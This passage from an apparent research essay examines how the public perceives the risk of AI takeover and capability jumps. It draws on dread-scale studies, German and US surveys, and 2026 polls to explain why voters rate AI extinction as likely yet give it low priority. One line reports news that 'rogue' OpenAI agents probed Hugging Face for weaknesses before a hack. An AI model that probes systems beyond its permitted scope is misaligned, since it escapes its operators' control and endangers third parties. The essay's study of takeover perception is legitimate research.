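| Pandemic | 26% | 53% | 37% |
| Asteroid (in Britain, any cosmic event) | 22% | 37% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 46% | 9% |

Much of the gap between 46% and 16% probably comes from the form of the question. A person can be concerned about all nine causes, and 1 in 10 were, but someone picking only three may leave out AI in favor of nuclear war or climate change. More people were concerned about AI than about asteroids, but fewer chose AI as a likely cause.

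Naming a danger also raises concern about it. In a 2023 poll, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction before YouGov mentioned any causes. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, which is only one way it could happen. A similar effect may explain why people offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes.

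Rethink Priorities found that 9% of respondents named AI when given no list, compared with about 17% in an earlier British poll that provided one. The share for climate change was higher without a list (58%) than with one (38%). The researchers suggest that extinction by AI may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that people think of it but worry about looking silly. Either explanation would mean that more people find the idea plausible than mention it unprompted.

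More people chose asteroids than AI in both polls that limited them to three answers, although NASA knows of no large asteroid likely to hit the Earth in the next 100 years. Some respondents may have been thinking of much longer periods, since YouGov's 2025 question set no time limit. People can also easily picture how an asteroid could kill everyone, and most have heard that one wiped out the dinosaurs.

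### Features that help a catastrophe hold attention

The evidence behind these features varies widely. Even the experiments mostly measured what people believed, not how long they kept thinking about a danger.

| Feature | Type of evidence | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| People can easily recall similar events | Experiments and cases | Lists of famous names; flying after September 11 |
| People can easily picture it | Experiments, with mixed results, and cases | The invented disease; imagined terrorist attacks; *The Day After* |
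| Other people are visibly alarmed | Experiments with urns, and cases | Love Canal; Alar |
| A smaller event seems to warn of worse | Cases | Three Mile Island; the comet that hit Jupiter |
| Someone works to keep it in the news | Cases | Lois Gibbs; the campaign against Alar |
| It has a known date | One case | The year 2000 bug |
| Someone is clearly able to act | Cases | NASA's asteroid search; the year 2000 bug |

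## Do AI takeover and capability jumps have the features that people dread?

AI ranked below asteroids in two polls on the most likely causes of human extinction, perhaps because AI takeover lacks the qualities that make a hazard frightening. One way to check this is to rate takeover and capability jumps separately on the nine scales of the 1978 questionnaire. A takeover would itself be the catastrophe, whereas any harm from a capability jump depends on what happens next.

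### Takeover and a jump on the nine scales

No participants in the studies below rated a takeover or a capability jump on the nine scales, so every placement in the table is inferred from what each event would involve. The last column gives the closest thing researchers have measured.

| Scale | AI takeover (inferred) | Capability jump (inferred) | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Involuntary, unless people hand over control bit by bit | Mixed: people choose to use the products, but not whether companies build stronger ones | None |
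| Immediacy | Immediate in a sudden takeover, delayed in a gradual one | Any harm comes later | None |
| Knowledge among those exposed | Poor | Poor | 74% of a US sample said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI |
| Scientific knowledge | Poor: experts disagree even about whether it is possible | Partial: tests can measure a jump afterwards, but forecasting one is hard | Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, which vary widely |
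| Control | Uncontrollable by definition | Mixed: users control their own use, but not the pace | Germans' ratings of AI that humans can no longer control |
| Newness | New as an event, old as a story | New abilities in familiar products | None |
| Chronic or catastrophic | Catastrophic | Neither, since a jump kills nobody by itself | None |
| Common or dread | Uncertain | Probably calm | Americans' concern about superintelligence |
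| Severity | Fatal in some versions; in others people survive without power | Not fatal by itself | Germans' ratings of AI that destroys humanity |

A sudden AI takeover that killed everyone would be uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary almost by definition. That covers four of the five scales most closely tied to dread risk in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data. The fifth, gut-level dread, is less certain. Someone who knows of AI takeover only from films can agree that it would be uncontrollable and fatal and still think about it calmly.

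A gradual takeover would probably score lower on dread. If companies and governments handed one decision after another to AI systems because the systems made better decisions, each step would look voluntary and reversible, and there might never be a day when anyone was hurt.

A capability jump has little in common with a dreaded hazard. It has no victims of its own, and it usually reaches people as a better version of something they already use. If it frightens them, it is probably because of its signal value, meaning what it suggests about future risks, as with the accident at Three Mile Island. But companies announce jumps in AI as good news, so the warning is less obvious than it was with a reactor accident.

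### Artificial intelligence among 1,004 risks

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which rate 1,004 sources of risk on the nine scales, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence in general. The researchers started with 10,351 nouns and verbs, then used human votes and software to pick out those that could be understood as risks. The software compared each word's meaning with hazards from earlier studies.

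In one sample, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were on a scale from −100 to 100. Another 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine scales. On average, about 150 people judged the riskiness of each item and about 47 rated it on the nine scales.

Hussain and colleagues analyse the items together and do not report AI's score or which hazards scored closest to it. The individual ratings are in an open data repository, but AI's score would still have two problems. The researchers finished collecting data on October 10, 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT launched, so most respondents had probably never talked to a capable chatbot. "Artificial intelligence" can also mean a spam filter, a self-driving car or a machine that kills everyone, so a rating of the phrase can't be used as a rating of takeover.

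In tests across the whole list, the nine scales predicted 82% of the variance in average riskiness for items that the researchers had held back when fitting the model. Adding data on free associations, the words that come to mind when people hear another word, raised this to 91%. A phrase's associations therefore seem to be connected with its perceived risk in ways that the nine scales miss. "AI takeover" might bring to mind a robot from a film or nothing at all, and even all nine ratings might not show the difference.

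One dimension, closely tied to dread and fatality, accounted for most of the variance in ratings of the list. Ratings of newness and of how well people know a risk were related to this dimension at least as strongly as to the next one. Dread and novelty, the classic two dimensions, may be less separate across a long and varied list than they looked with 30 hazards.

### Seventy-one AI scenarios in Germany

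Two studies from RWTH Aachen University come closer to covering takeover, although they did not use the nine scales. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared those people's answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The first study later appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* under almost the same title (2025), and the second appeared in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

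Each person saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they found it overall. The researchers converted the six possible answers to a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 as neutral. The table gives the average ratings from the 2024 versions, first the public's and then the experts'.

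| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Personal risk | Usefulness | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20, −76 | 42, 31 | −29, −76 | −43, −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18, −24 | 57, 44 | −24, −33 | −46, −51 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12, −47 | 39, 23 | −30, −61 | −43, −78 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18, −6 | 49, 16 | 5, 12 | −22, −4 |
| can optimize itself | 45, 58 | 43, 30 | 12, 58 | −10, 29 |
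| learns faster than humans | 61, 42 | 35, 9 | 22, 44 | −4, 16 |
| is misused by criminals | 68, 91 | 68, 78 | −27, −62 | −66, −92 |
| **Average of all 71** | **13, 25** | **35, 19** | **−5, 15** | **−20, −4** |

The public leaned towards thinking that AI would escape human control within ten years, and ranked this eighth of the 71 statements for personal risk. The destruction of humanity ranked only 28th, behind AI that writes the news (50) and AI that decides on hiring and firing (58). The researchers also asked about harm to society, and the answers correlated so closely with those on personal risk that one set was dropped, so the focus on personal risk does not explain the low ranking.

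Some people may have rated human extinction as low risk because they thought it unlikely, which would be the opposite of probability neglect. Across all 71 statements, though, the public's ratings of likelihood and risk were barely related, with a correlation of 0.15 that could easily be due to chance. The weak correlation doesn't establish neglect either, because the statements also differ in how bad the outcome would be.

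Some of the answers also look hasty. The public's average rating for the usefulness of destroying humanity was −29, when it would have been −100 if everyone had called it useless. The median respondent finished the survey in under ten minutes, and many may have ticked boxes near the middle. The experts answered more decisively, but only about 25 of them saw each statement, so their averages could easily be off by 20 points.

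### How much risk and benefit count

Brauner and colleagues then worked out how much perceived risk and perceived usefulness each contributed to a person's overall view of AI. Among the public, people who saw AI as ten points riskier, but equally useful, valued it 3.6 points lower on average. Those who saw it as ten points more useful, but equally risky, valued it 7.0 points higher. For experts, the figures were 2.0 and 6.2. Risk therefore had about half the weight of usefulness for the public and about a third for the experts.

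These weights explain why some people like AI more than others do. Risk counted for more when the researchers instead compared scenarios, using the public's average rating of each. The weights were 0.50 for risk and 0.71 for benefit, and the two together accounted for 96% of the variance in value. Likelihood was not reliably related to value.

The same kind of formula works for human extinction. Brauner and colleagues' fullest model predicts an overall value of about −41 for "destroys humanity" from its average risk and usefulness, and the actual figure was −43. Respondents seem to have rated the end of humanity like any other item with moderate risk and low usefulness, without marking it down further for its scale. That fits Schubert, Caviola and Faber's study of extinction.

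### Sixteen concerns in the United States

Neither German study measured worry. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, describes an October 2025 study that did. In it, 403 people in the United States rated how concerned they were about each of 16 issues with AI, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

AI misinformation worried people most, followed by scams and then surveillance by authoritarian governments. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, came 13th, between people secretly using AI for their work and low-quality AI content. The averages in the middle of the list were close together, so the order there is uncertain, but superintelligence clearly worried people less than the top three issues.

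Even the low-ranked issues, except the suffering of AI systems, averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". People could say they were very concerned about all 16 issues, so the ranking does not measure which ones they would prioritize.

Neither item exactly describes a takeover. Ceding control is a gradual handover, and superintelligence combines a very large capability jump with a possible loss of control. The wording may also have mattered, because the definition of superintelligence called it a "hypothetical scenario", while the definition of scams listed fake calls and messages that many people have already received.

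The top two concerns were things that had already happened to people or been in the news. In terms of the nine scales, they were better known and less new than superintelligence. If AI follows the pattern of Fox-Glassman and Weber's 30 hazards, being new and poorly understood won't make takeover more alarming, and may make it less so.

The study also tested whether vivid details raise concern. Half of the participants read only a short definition of each issue, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence described a billion AIs working together, each smarter than the smartest humans, and closed with the possible end of all life on Earth. Across all 16 issues, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

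Travis M. suggests that people may already have had stable opinions, or may have been too concerned for a description to add much. The comparison pooled all 16 issues, so an effect on superintelligence alone could have gone unnoticed. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that people are calm about AI takeover only because they haven't heard it described in enough detail.

### Seeing the benefits and missing the risk

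People may dread AI less because they find it useful. A technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, but Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that the more beneficial people considered an activity or technology, the less risky they tended to rate it. This pattern was linked to how favourably a person viewed the activity or technology overall. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people confuse the two judgments, letting their general like or dislike influence both.

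Later experiments can show that seeing a benefit lowers perceived risk, which a correlation can't. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson gave people information designed to make them feel better or worse about technologies such as nuclear power. Information about benefits also changed judgments of risk, and information about risks changed judgments of benefit. In another experiment, the link between perceived risk and benefit grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as you'd expect if they were relying on a feeling.

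Among the German public, people who saw AI as more useful also tended to see it as less risky, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30. Across the 71 scenarios, the public's correlation was −0.52. The format may explain part of this, since each person rated risk and usefulness one after the other. Risk and benefit were barely related in the 1978 study, where separate groups judged them.

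The scenarios closest to a capability jump don't follow the pattern well. The public saw some use in AI that can optimize itself and none in AI that destroys humanity, but rated their personal risk almost the same, at 43 and 42. AI that is more intelligent than humans got a higher risk rating than either. Usefulness seems to have changed people's overall view instead, which was only slightly negative for self-optimizing AI but strongly negative for AI that destroys humanity.

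Using AI or feeling able to handle it may also reduce fear, but the evidence is mixed. Brauner and colleagues found that Germans who felt more prepared to use AI saw it as slightly less risky and somewhat more useful. In the American study, how much people said they knew about AI was unrelated to how concerned they were.

These AI studies are all surveys. Neither the Aachen researchers nor Travis M. ran an experiment to test whether learning about a benefit of AI changes how people judge the danger of takeover. Researchers could tell one group about an AI system that helps doctors find tumours, tell another group nothing, and then ask both about takeover. If the first group rated takeover as less likely or less frightening, learning about a benefit unrelated to the danger would have reduced their sense of that danger.

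### Underestimating fast growth

A capability jump can also fail to alarm people beforehand because they don't expect it. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series passes 22,000. Someone who kept adding the last increase, 93, would expect only 613, less than 3% of the correct figure.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied this tendency, now called exponential growth bias, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They asked people to extend series and graphs that were growing exponentially, by the same factor at each step. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to answer below 10% of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with things that grow improved their answers.

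During the first COVID-19 wave in the United States, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that people thought the virus was spreading at a steady pace and underestimated its growth. Helping people avoid this mistake increased their support for social distancing. Exponential growth bias can therefore affect how people want to respond to a danger, as well as their estimates of its growth.

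Neither of these studies was about AI. If some ability of AI systems doubled every six months, it would be 64 times as great after three years. Someone who expected the first six months' gain to repeat would expect it to be only seven times as great, but they would need to know the early figures to make even that forecast. The news reported case counts every day during the pandemic, whereas there is no single measure of AI that most people follow. People might fail to expect a jump because they have never seen the trend, even if they could extend it correctly.

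The German results offer a rough check on whether the public simply underestimates AI's growth. If it does, it should expect less of AI than experts do. On average it did, rating likelihood at 13 against the experts' 25. But the public often gave higher ratings than the experts for the most advanced abilities, including AI learning faster than humans, becoming more intelligent than humans and escaping human control. These respondents may have been thinking of films or warnings in the news rather than extending a trend.

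Even where exponential growth bias applies, its effect on dread is hard to predict. It makes a jump seem less likely beforehand, which probably reduces worry. But people who expected slow progress would be more surprised if a jump came, and a surprise can have more signal value than an expected event.

### A jump in mathematics

A jump in mathematics took place in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds becoming infinite, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven problems with a prize of $1 million each. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would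 you ruin your career?*

The proof scores low on almost every feature that makes people fear a hazard. It killed nobody, and planes and weather forecasts worked the same the next day. Its signal value was clear mainly to readers who knew how hard the problem was, because someone who has never heard of the Navier–Stokes equations can't tell whether solving them in 88 hours is alarming or routine.

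It is unclear whether the general public noticed the proof. Press coverage shows that people could have read about it, but not that they did or that it worried them. A good test would have asked similar samples the same open-ended question about AI in August and October, and counted how many people mentioned mathematics or faster progress unprompted. A general rise in concern about AI that autumn would be weaker evidence, because there was plenty of other AI news that could have caused it.

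People may notice a capability jump more when they can try the new system themselves. Brauner and colleagues describe a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found that coverage of AI increased and became more negative after the launch. Headlines don't measure how readers felt. The Basel Risk Norms could provide a baseline for that, because they record how people rated "artificial intelligence" just before the launch. Researchers could ask a similar sample to rate it again, and add "AI takeover" to the list.

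## Why do many people expect an AI catastrophe and few make it a priority?

The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. As The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The rest of the table follows from these three figures:

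| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| **All voters** | **6%** | **94%** | **100%** |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely gave AI priority, compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters. About 2% of all voters gave both answers, and about 1.6% would have done so if the two answers were unrelated. The published percentages are whole numbers, so the true overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Even at 3%, nearly nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely put two other issues first.

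Most voters who made AI a priority did not call extinction likely either. They presumably had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

The magazine's headline overstates its data. Respondents could name only two problems, so a voter who cares a great deal about AI could have left it out because she considered two others more urgent.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, some of the people who build or finance the most advanced AI warned publicly about where it was heading. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Anthropic head Dario Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development. Company leaders wanted to give government regulation time to catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). President Trump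 opposed a slowdown, saying China would gain an advantage.

On September 16, the Express Tribune also reported that "rogue" OpenAI agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. The month's news included both dramatic reports and a public quarrel between powerful people, which tend to magnify a risk as news of it spreads.

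Several pollsters surveyed the public within two weeks. Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 US adults for Politico from September 13 to 15. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. Given a choice, 48% said AI was already good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. About half believed the AI leaders meant their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

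CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the highest figure, 73%. In late September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But a person can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially be a threat while thinking it very unlikely.

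The 73% also includes people with different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Only the second danger resembles an AI takeover. The Aachen survey found a similar ranking of fears in Germany.

Answers to differently worded questions cannot be compared directly. The Argument asked in spring whether extinction was likely, Public First asked in September how great the risk was, and Quinnipiac asked about concern. The increase across these polls, from 27% to 63% to 73%, therefore doesn't show that the warnings worked.

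Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and September. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives changed little, and was 53% in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of September 18–21, reports larger changes in opinion. The warnings may have changed people's views of AI in general more than their expectations for their own lives, though two polls are weak evidence for that.

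### Who became more concerned after 2023?

YouGov has asked Americans several times how much it concerns them that AI might wipe out humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, as YouGov reports in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

Concern dipped in late 2024 rather than rising steadily. MarketingProfs reports that 36% of all adults in YouGov's poll at that time were very or somewhat concerned, a lower share than among either liberals or conservatives the year before. More than a year had passed since the warnings of 2023, when many AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. The dip is consistent with public concern fading when the news moves on, although a change in who answered could also produce a difference of a few points.

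News alone can't explain why only liberals ended up more concerned, since conservatives lived through the same three years. People may have followed the views of politicians. Trump dismissed the danger, which may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. Other September polls show the same division. In Public First's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In YouGov's poll later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

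YouGov's question has the same weakness as the dread ratings, and asking it repeatedly doesn't fix this. A respondent may say she is very concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is.

### How high did AI rank before the November election?

Shortly before the November 3 congressional elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) summarised a survey of 1,119 adults. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago, carried out the survey from October 8 to 12. The table shows how many respondents counted each issue among the most important for their vote.

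| Issue | Share |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| The cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

The 35% is not evidence of a rise from The Argument's 6%, because these respondents could choose many issues. The five shares add up to 337%, so respondents chose more than three of these five issues on average. AI might have had 35% on such a list in May as well. To find out whether the September warnings raised AI's priority, The Argument would have to ask voters its spring question again, and then once more some months later to see whether any rise had lasted.

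AP-NORC's polls show that the priority people give AI depends heavily on what it is compared with. Two weeks earlier, about 8 in 10 adults had said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But that question covered goals for AI policy, such as protecting workers or competing with China, so respondents didn't have to rank AI above concerns like food prices.

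*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar ranking of issues in Gallup's October poll, with the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top. In the same poll, 30% of registered voters called the construction of data centres extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran. Data centres are the part of AI that people can see where they live. Quinnipiac found that 72% opposed having one in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters said the same in exit polls.

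Senior congressional staffers had expected AI to matter little to voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres.

### Do warnings of catastrophe change minds?

Polls taken after a news event can't isolate the effect of a warning, because other news changes too. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi avoided this problem by running three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, headlines about harm it already does to society, or headlines about its benefits. They then measured how concerned people were about each kind of risk.

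Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it. They did not lower concern about present harms, although many critics of such warnings had feared they would. People were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

The experiments show that a few headlines can change what people say moments later, but not how long the change lasts. Participants also never had to rank AI against issues such as rents or hospitals. A headline could raise concern about extinction without moving AI up a voter's list of priorities.

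In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, and the one about existential risk came last. Advocacy groups ran the test to learn how to talk to the public. It measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone went on to sign a petition, donate or vote differently. People may also dislike a message about extinction either because they find it silly or because they find it so believable that they would rather not hear it.

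*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event on the subject. An event allows far more time for explanation than a headline does. But these people had chosen to come, so they were probably more curious about AI than most voters, and perhaps more willing to change their minds about it. A change in their views would be weak evidence of how people who never go to such events would respond.

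### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations could account for why many people expect an AI catastrophe but few make it a priority. Most sound plausible after the fact, so it helps to write down what we would expect to see if each were true.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A threshold of concern | People who think a catastrophe likely enough give AI far higher priority than everyone else |
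| Missing imagery | Priority rises once people have a concrete picture of a takeover |
| No sense that one can act | Priority is higher among people who see a party, a law or an effort of their own that could help |
| Avoidance of thoughts of death | People turn away from extinction but not from AI's other harms |
| Nearer worries | AI ranks higher among people with few pressing problems, or when it makes one of those problems worse |
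| Answers that express little belief | Fewer people claim to expect extinction when the answer costs them something |

### A threshold is hard to square with "likely"

The threshold model seems at first to fail here. Some voters call extinction likely, which puts its probability far above any threshold that insurance researchers have proposed. Yet these voters made AI a priority hardly more often than other voters did.

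The model could still be correct if voters consider risk one year at a time and expect the catastrophe to come late. Suppose a voter believes there is an even chance of extinction over the next century. If the risk is the same every year, that comes to about 0.7% a year, less than the 1% flood risk that many households ignore. She could truthfully call extinction likely and still treat this year's chance as zero.

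Pollsters could test this by asking people when they expect the catastrophe. If the threshold explains the gap, voters who expect it within ten years should rank AI much higher as a priority than those who expect it within a hundred. If both groups rank AI equally low, something else must explain the gap.

### Pictures and nearer worries

The Argument's pollsters, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until it touches their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. He says polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly the decision would hurt Republicans once it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue.

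Their poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which the pollsters describe as the two most exposed to AI. Supporting a ban is different from making the issue a priority, though, and voters may have had other reasons to protect factory jobs.

People may give AI catastrophe low priority because they can't picture it, or because they can but have more immediate concerns, such as paying rent. A good description of the danger should help only in the first case. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern, but the longer descriptions in Travis M.'s study made no reliable difference. Both studies measured concern rather than priority, so neither shows what would make people prioritize the risk.

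Job losses are a better comparison because people can easily picture losing a job. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Yet AI ranked far below the cost of living among voters' priorities. If the AI harm that people picture most easily has not raised AI's rank much, a lack of imagery can't be the whole reason the rank is low.

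Expecting job losses in general is also different from expecting to lose one's own job. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year before. The questions about general and personal job loss differ in other ways too, but in YouGov's late 2024 poll, people were also more likely to expect AI to harm society and the economy than their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, is one of the minority who worry about their own jobs. He told Ortutay and Sanders that job losses were his main concern about AI and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

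If personal danger most affects what people want from government, as Sjöberg found for other technologies, priority should follow the 27% more closely than the 79%. A pollster could check this by asking the same workers about their own jobs and their top issues.

People may think of extinction the way they think of national job losses, as something that happens to the country or the species rather than to them, even though it would affect everyone.

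### Whom would a worried voter vote for?

A voter can think a problem is serious and still not make it a priority because she sees nothing to do about it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters had a clearer preference on health care costs. In a September poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 42% of registered voters trusted the Democrats and 22% trusted the Republicans.

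Voters have good reason to set aside an issue on which the parties look equally bad. In October, AP-NORC asked specifically about issues that mattered for people's vote, so this could explain part of the gap between health care and AI in that poll. It explains less about a general ranking of national problems.

Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said neither the Trump administration nor Congress took AI's dangers seriously enough. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

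People support action on AI even when they doubt it will happen. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns to limit AI, found that Americans saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. Supporting a pause in a survey takes no effort and doesn't require giving up anything else, so people can do so while giving the issue very low priority.

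Research on frightening messages gives this explanation some independent support. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. They found that such messages moderately changed what people thought and did, and worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. Most of the papers dealt with matters such as smoking or disease, where a person can protect herself, but no individual can protect herself from an AI takeover in a comparable way.

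Voters' low concern about AI and the lack of candidates with distinct AI policies could also reinforce each other. If congressional staff believe that voters don't care about AI, candidates have little reason to offer a distinct policy on it, and voters then can't choose between candidates on that issue. The polls are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Researchers could test it directly by telling some voters about two candidates with opposed AI policies, telling others nothing, and comparing how high the two groups rank the issue.

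### Avoiding the thought of death

Another idea is that people avoid thinking about extinction because it reminds them that they will die. It draws on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s to explain how people cope with knowing they will die. Researchers have had trouble replicating the theory's findings. Its best-known prediction is that a reminder of death makes people defend their country's values more strongly. Richard Klein and colleagues reported in 2022 that 21 laboratories had tested this on about 2,200 participants and found no reliable effect. The experiment did not test whether people avoid subjects that remind them of death.

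The AI data provide little support for the avoidance explanation. Nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were concerned about human survival, and headlines about catastrophe made Hoes and Gilardi's participants more concerned. People might still avoid the subject when they aren't being interviewed. But avoidance of death can't explain why job losses have failed to make AI a leading issue.

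Existential risk came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, which does fit avoidance. It fits disbelief and helplessness equally well.

### Do people mean it?

The gap would largely disappear if many respondents who say AI will probably destroy humanity don't really believe it. Some may be expressing dislike of AI companies or a gloomy mood. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of adults thought AI developers were trying to give themselves more power, and people who think this can use a question about extinction to protest.

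Public First's result is the hardest to take literally. If 17% of American adults were almost certain that AI would soon destroy humanity, tens of millions of people would have reason to rethink long-term plans such as their pensions. Some respondents may have meant only that a risk almost certainly exists, which is a much weaker claim.

People give similar answers about other catastrophes. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% said that climate change made them think humanity was doomed. Presumably most of those who said so were still studying, looking for work or saving for something.

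Researchers can test how sincerely people answer questions about ordinary facts by paying them for correct answers. John Bullock and colleagues did this in 2015 with political questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree, such as whether unemployment had gone up. Small payments shrank the gap between the parties by more than half, so many of the original answers had expressed party loyalty more than belief.

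Someone who bets on extinction has to be paid in advance, because nobody could collect afterwards. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. A pollster could offer respondents a similar deal, such as $20 now in return for $60 in ten years. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 90% would repay $6 on average by their own estimate, and so should accept. People who are short of cash would also accept, so the pollster would have to check whether respondents who call extinction likely accept more often than others with similar incomes.

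The 27% in The Argument's poll is weak evidence of what voters expect unless respondents believe the answers they give. If they do, most of those voters believe in the danger and still rank it low, so something other than disbelief must explain the low ranking.

### What the data can separate

A threshold of concern can't explain why voters who think extinction is likely give AI such low priority, unless most of them also think extinction is far off. A lack of mental images and a reluctance to think about death can explain why people are indifferent to an AI takeover, but not why people who expect AI to destroy jobs also rank it low.

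People who expect an AI catastrophe may not make it a priority because nearer worries compete with it, because they lack political options for acting on it, or because they only half mean their answers to pollsters. All three reasons may apply to the same voter. She may half believe a warning she heard on the news, see no candidate who would act on it, and have a medical bill to pay that week. Existing polls would show that she is concerned about extinction and puts health care first, but not which reason mattered most.

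## Are these reactions mistakes, and what do they mean for decisions made in advance?

A voter who says AI is likely to cause human extinction but puts health care first may be making a mistake, or she may have good reasons that no pollster asked about. Scholars have long argued over a similar question, whether governments should follow the public or the experts when the public fears a hazard far more or far less than the death toll seems to justify. Cass Sunstein thinks many of these reactions are errors that expert bodies should keep in check. Paul Slovic thinks they often reflect values that experts leave out. The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks many disputes about risk are really about what kind of society people want.

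### Sunstein's case for expert checks

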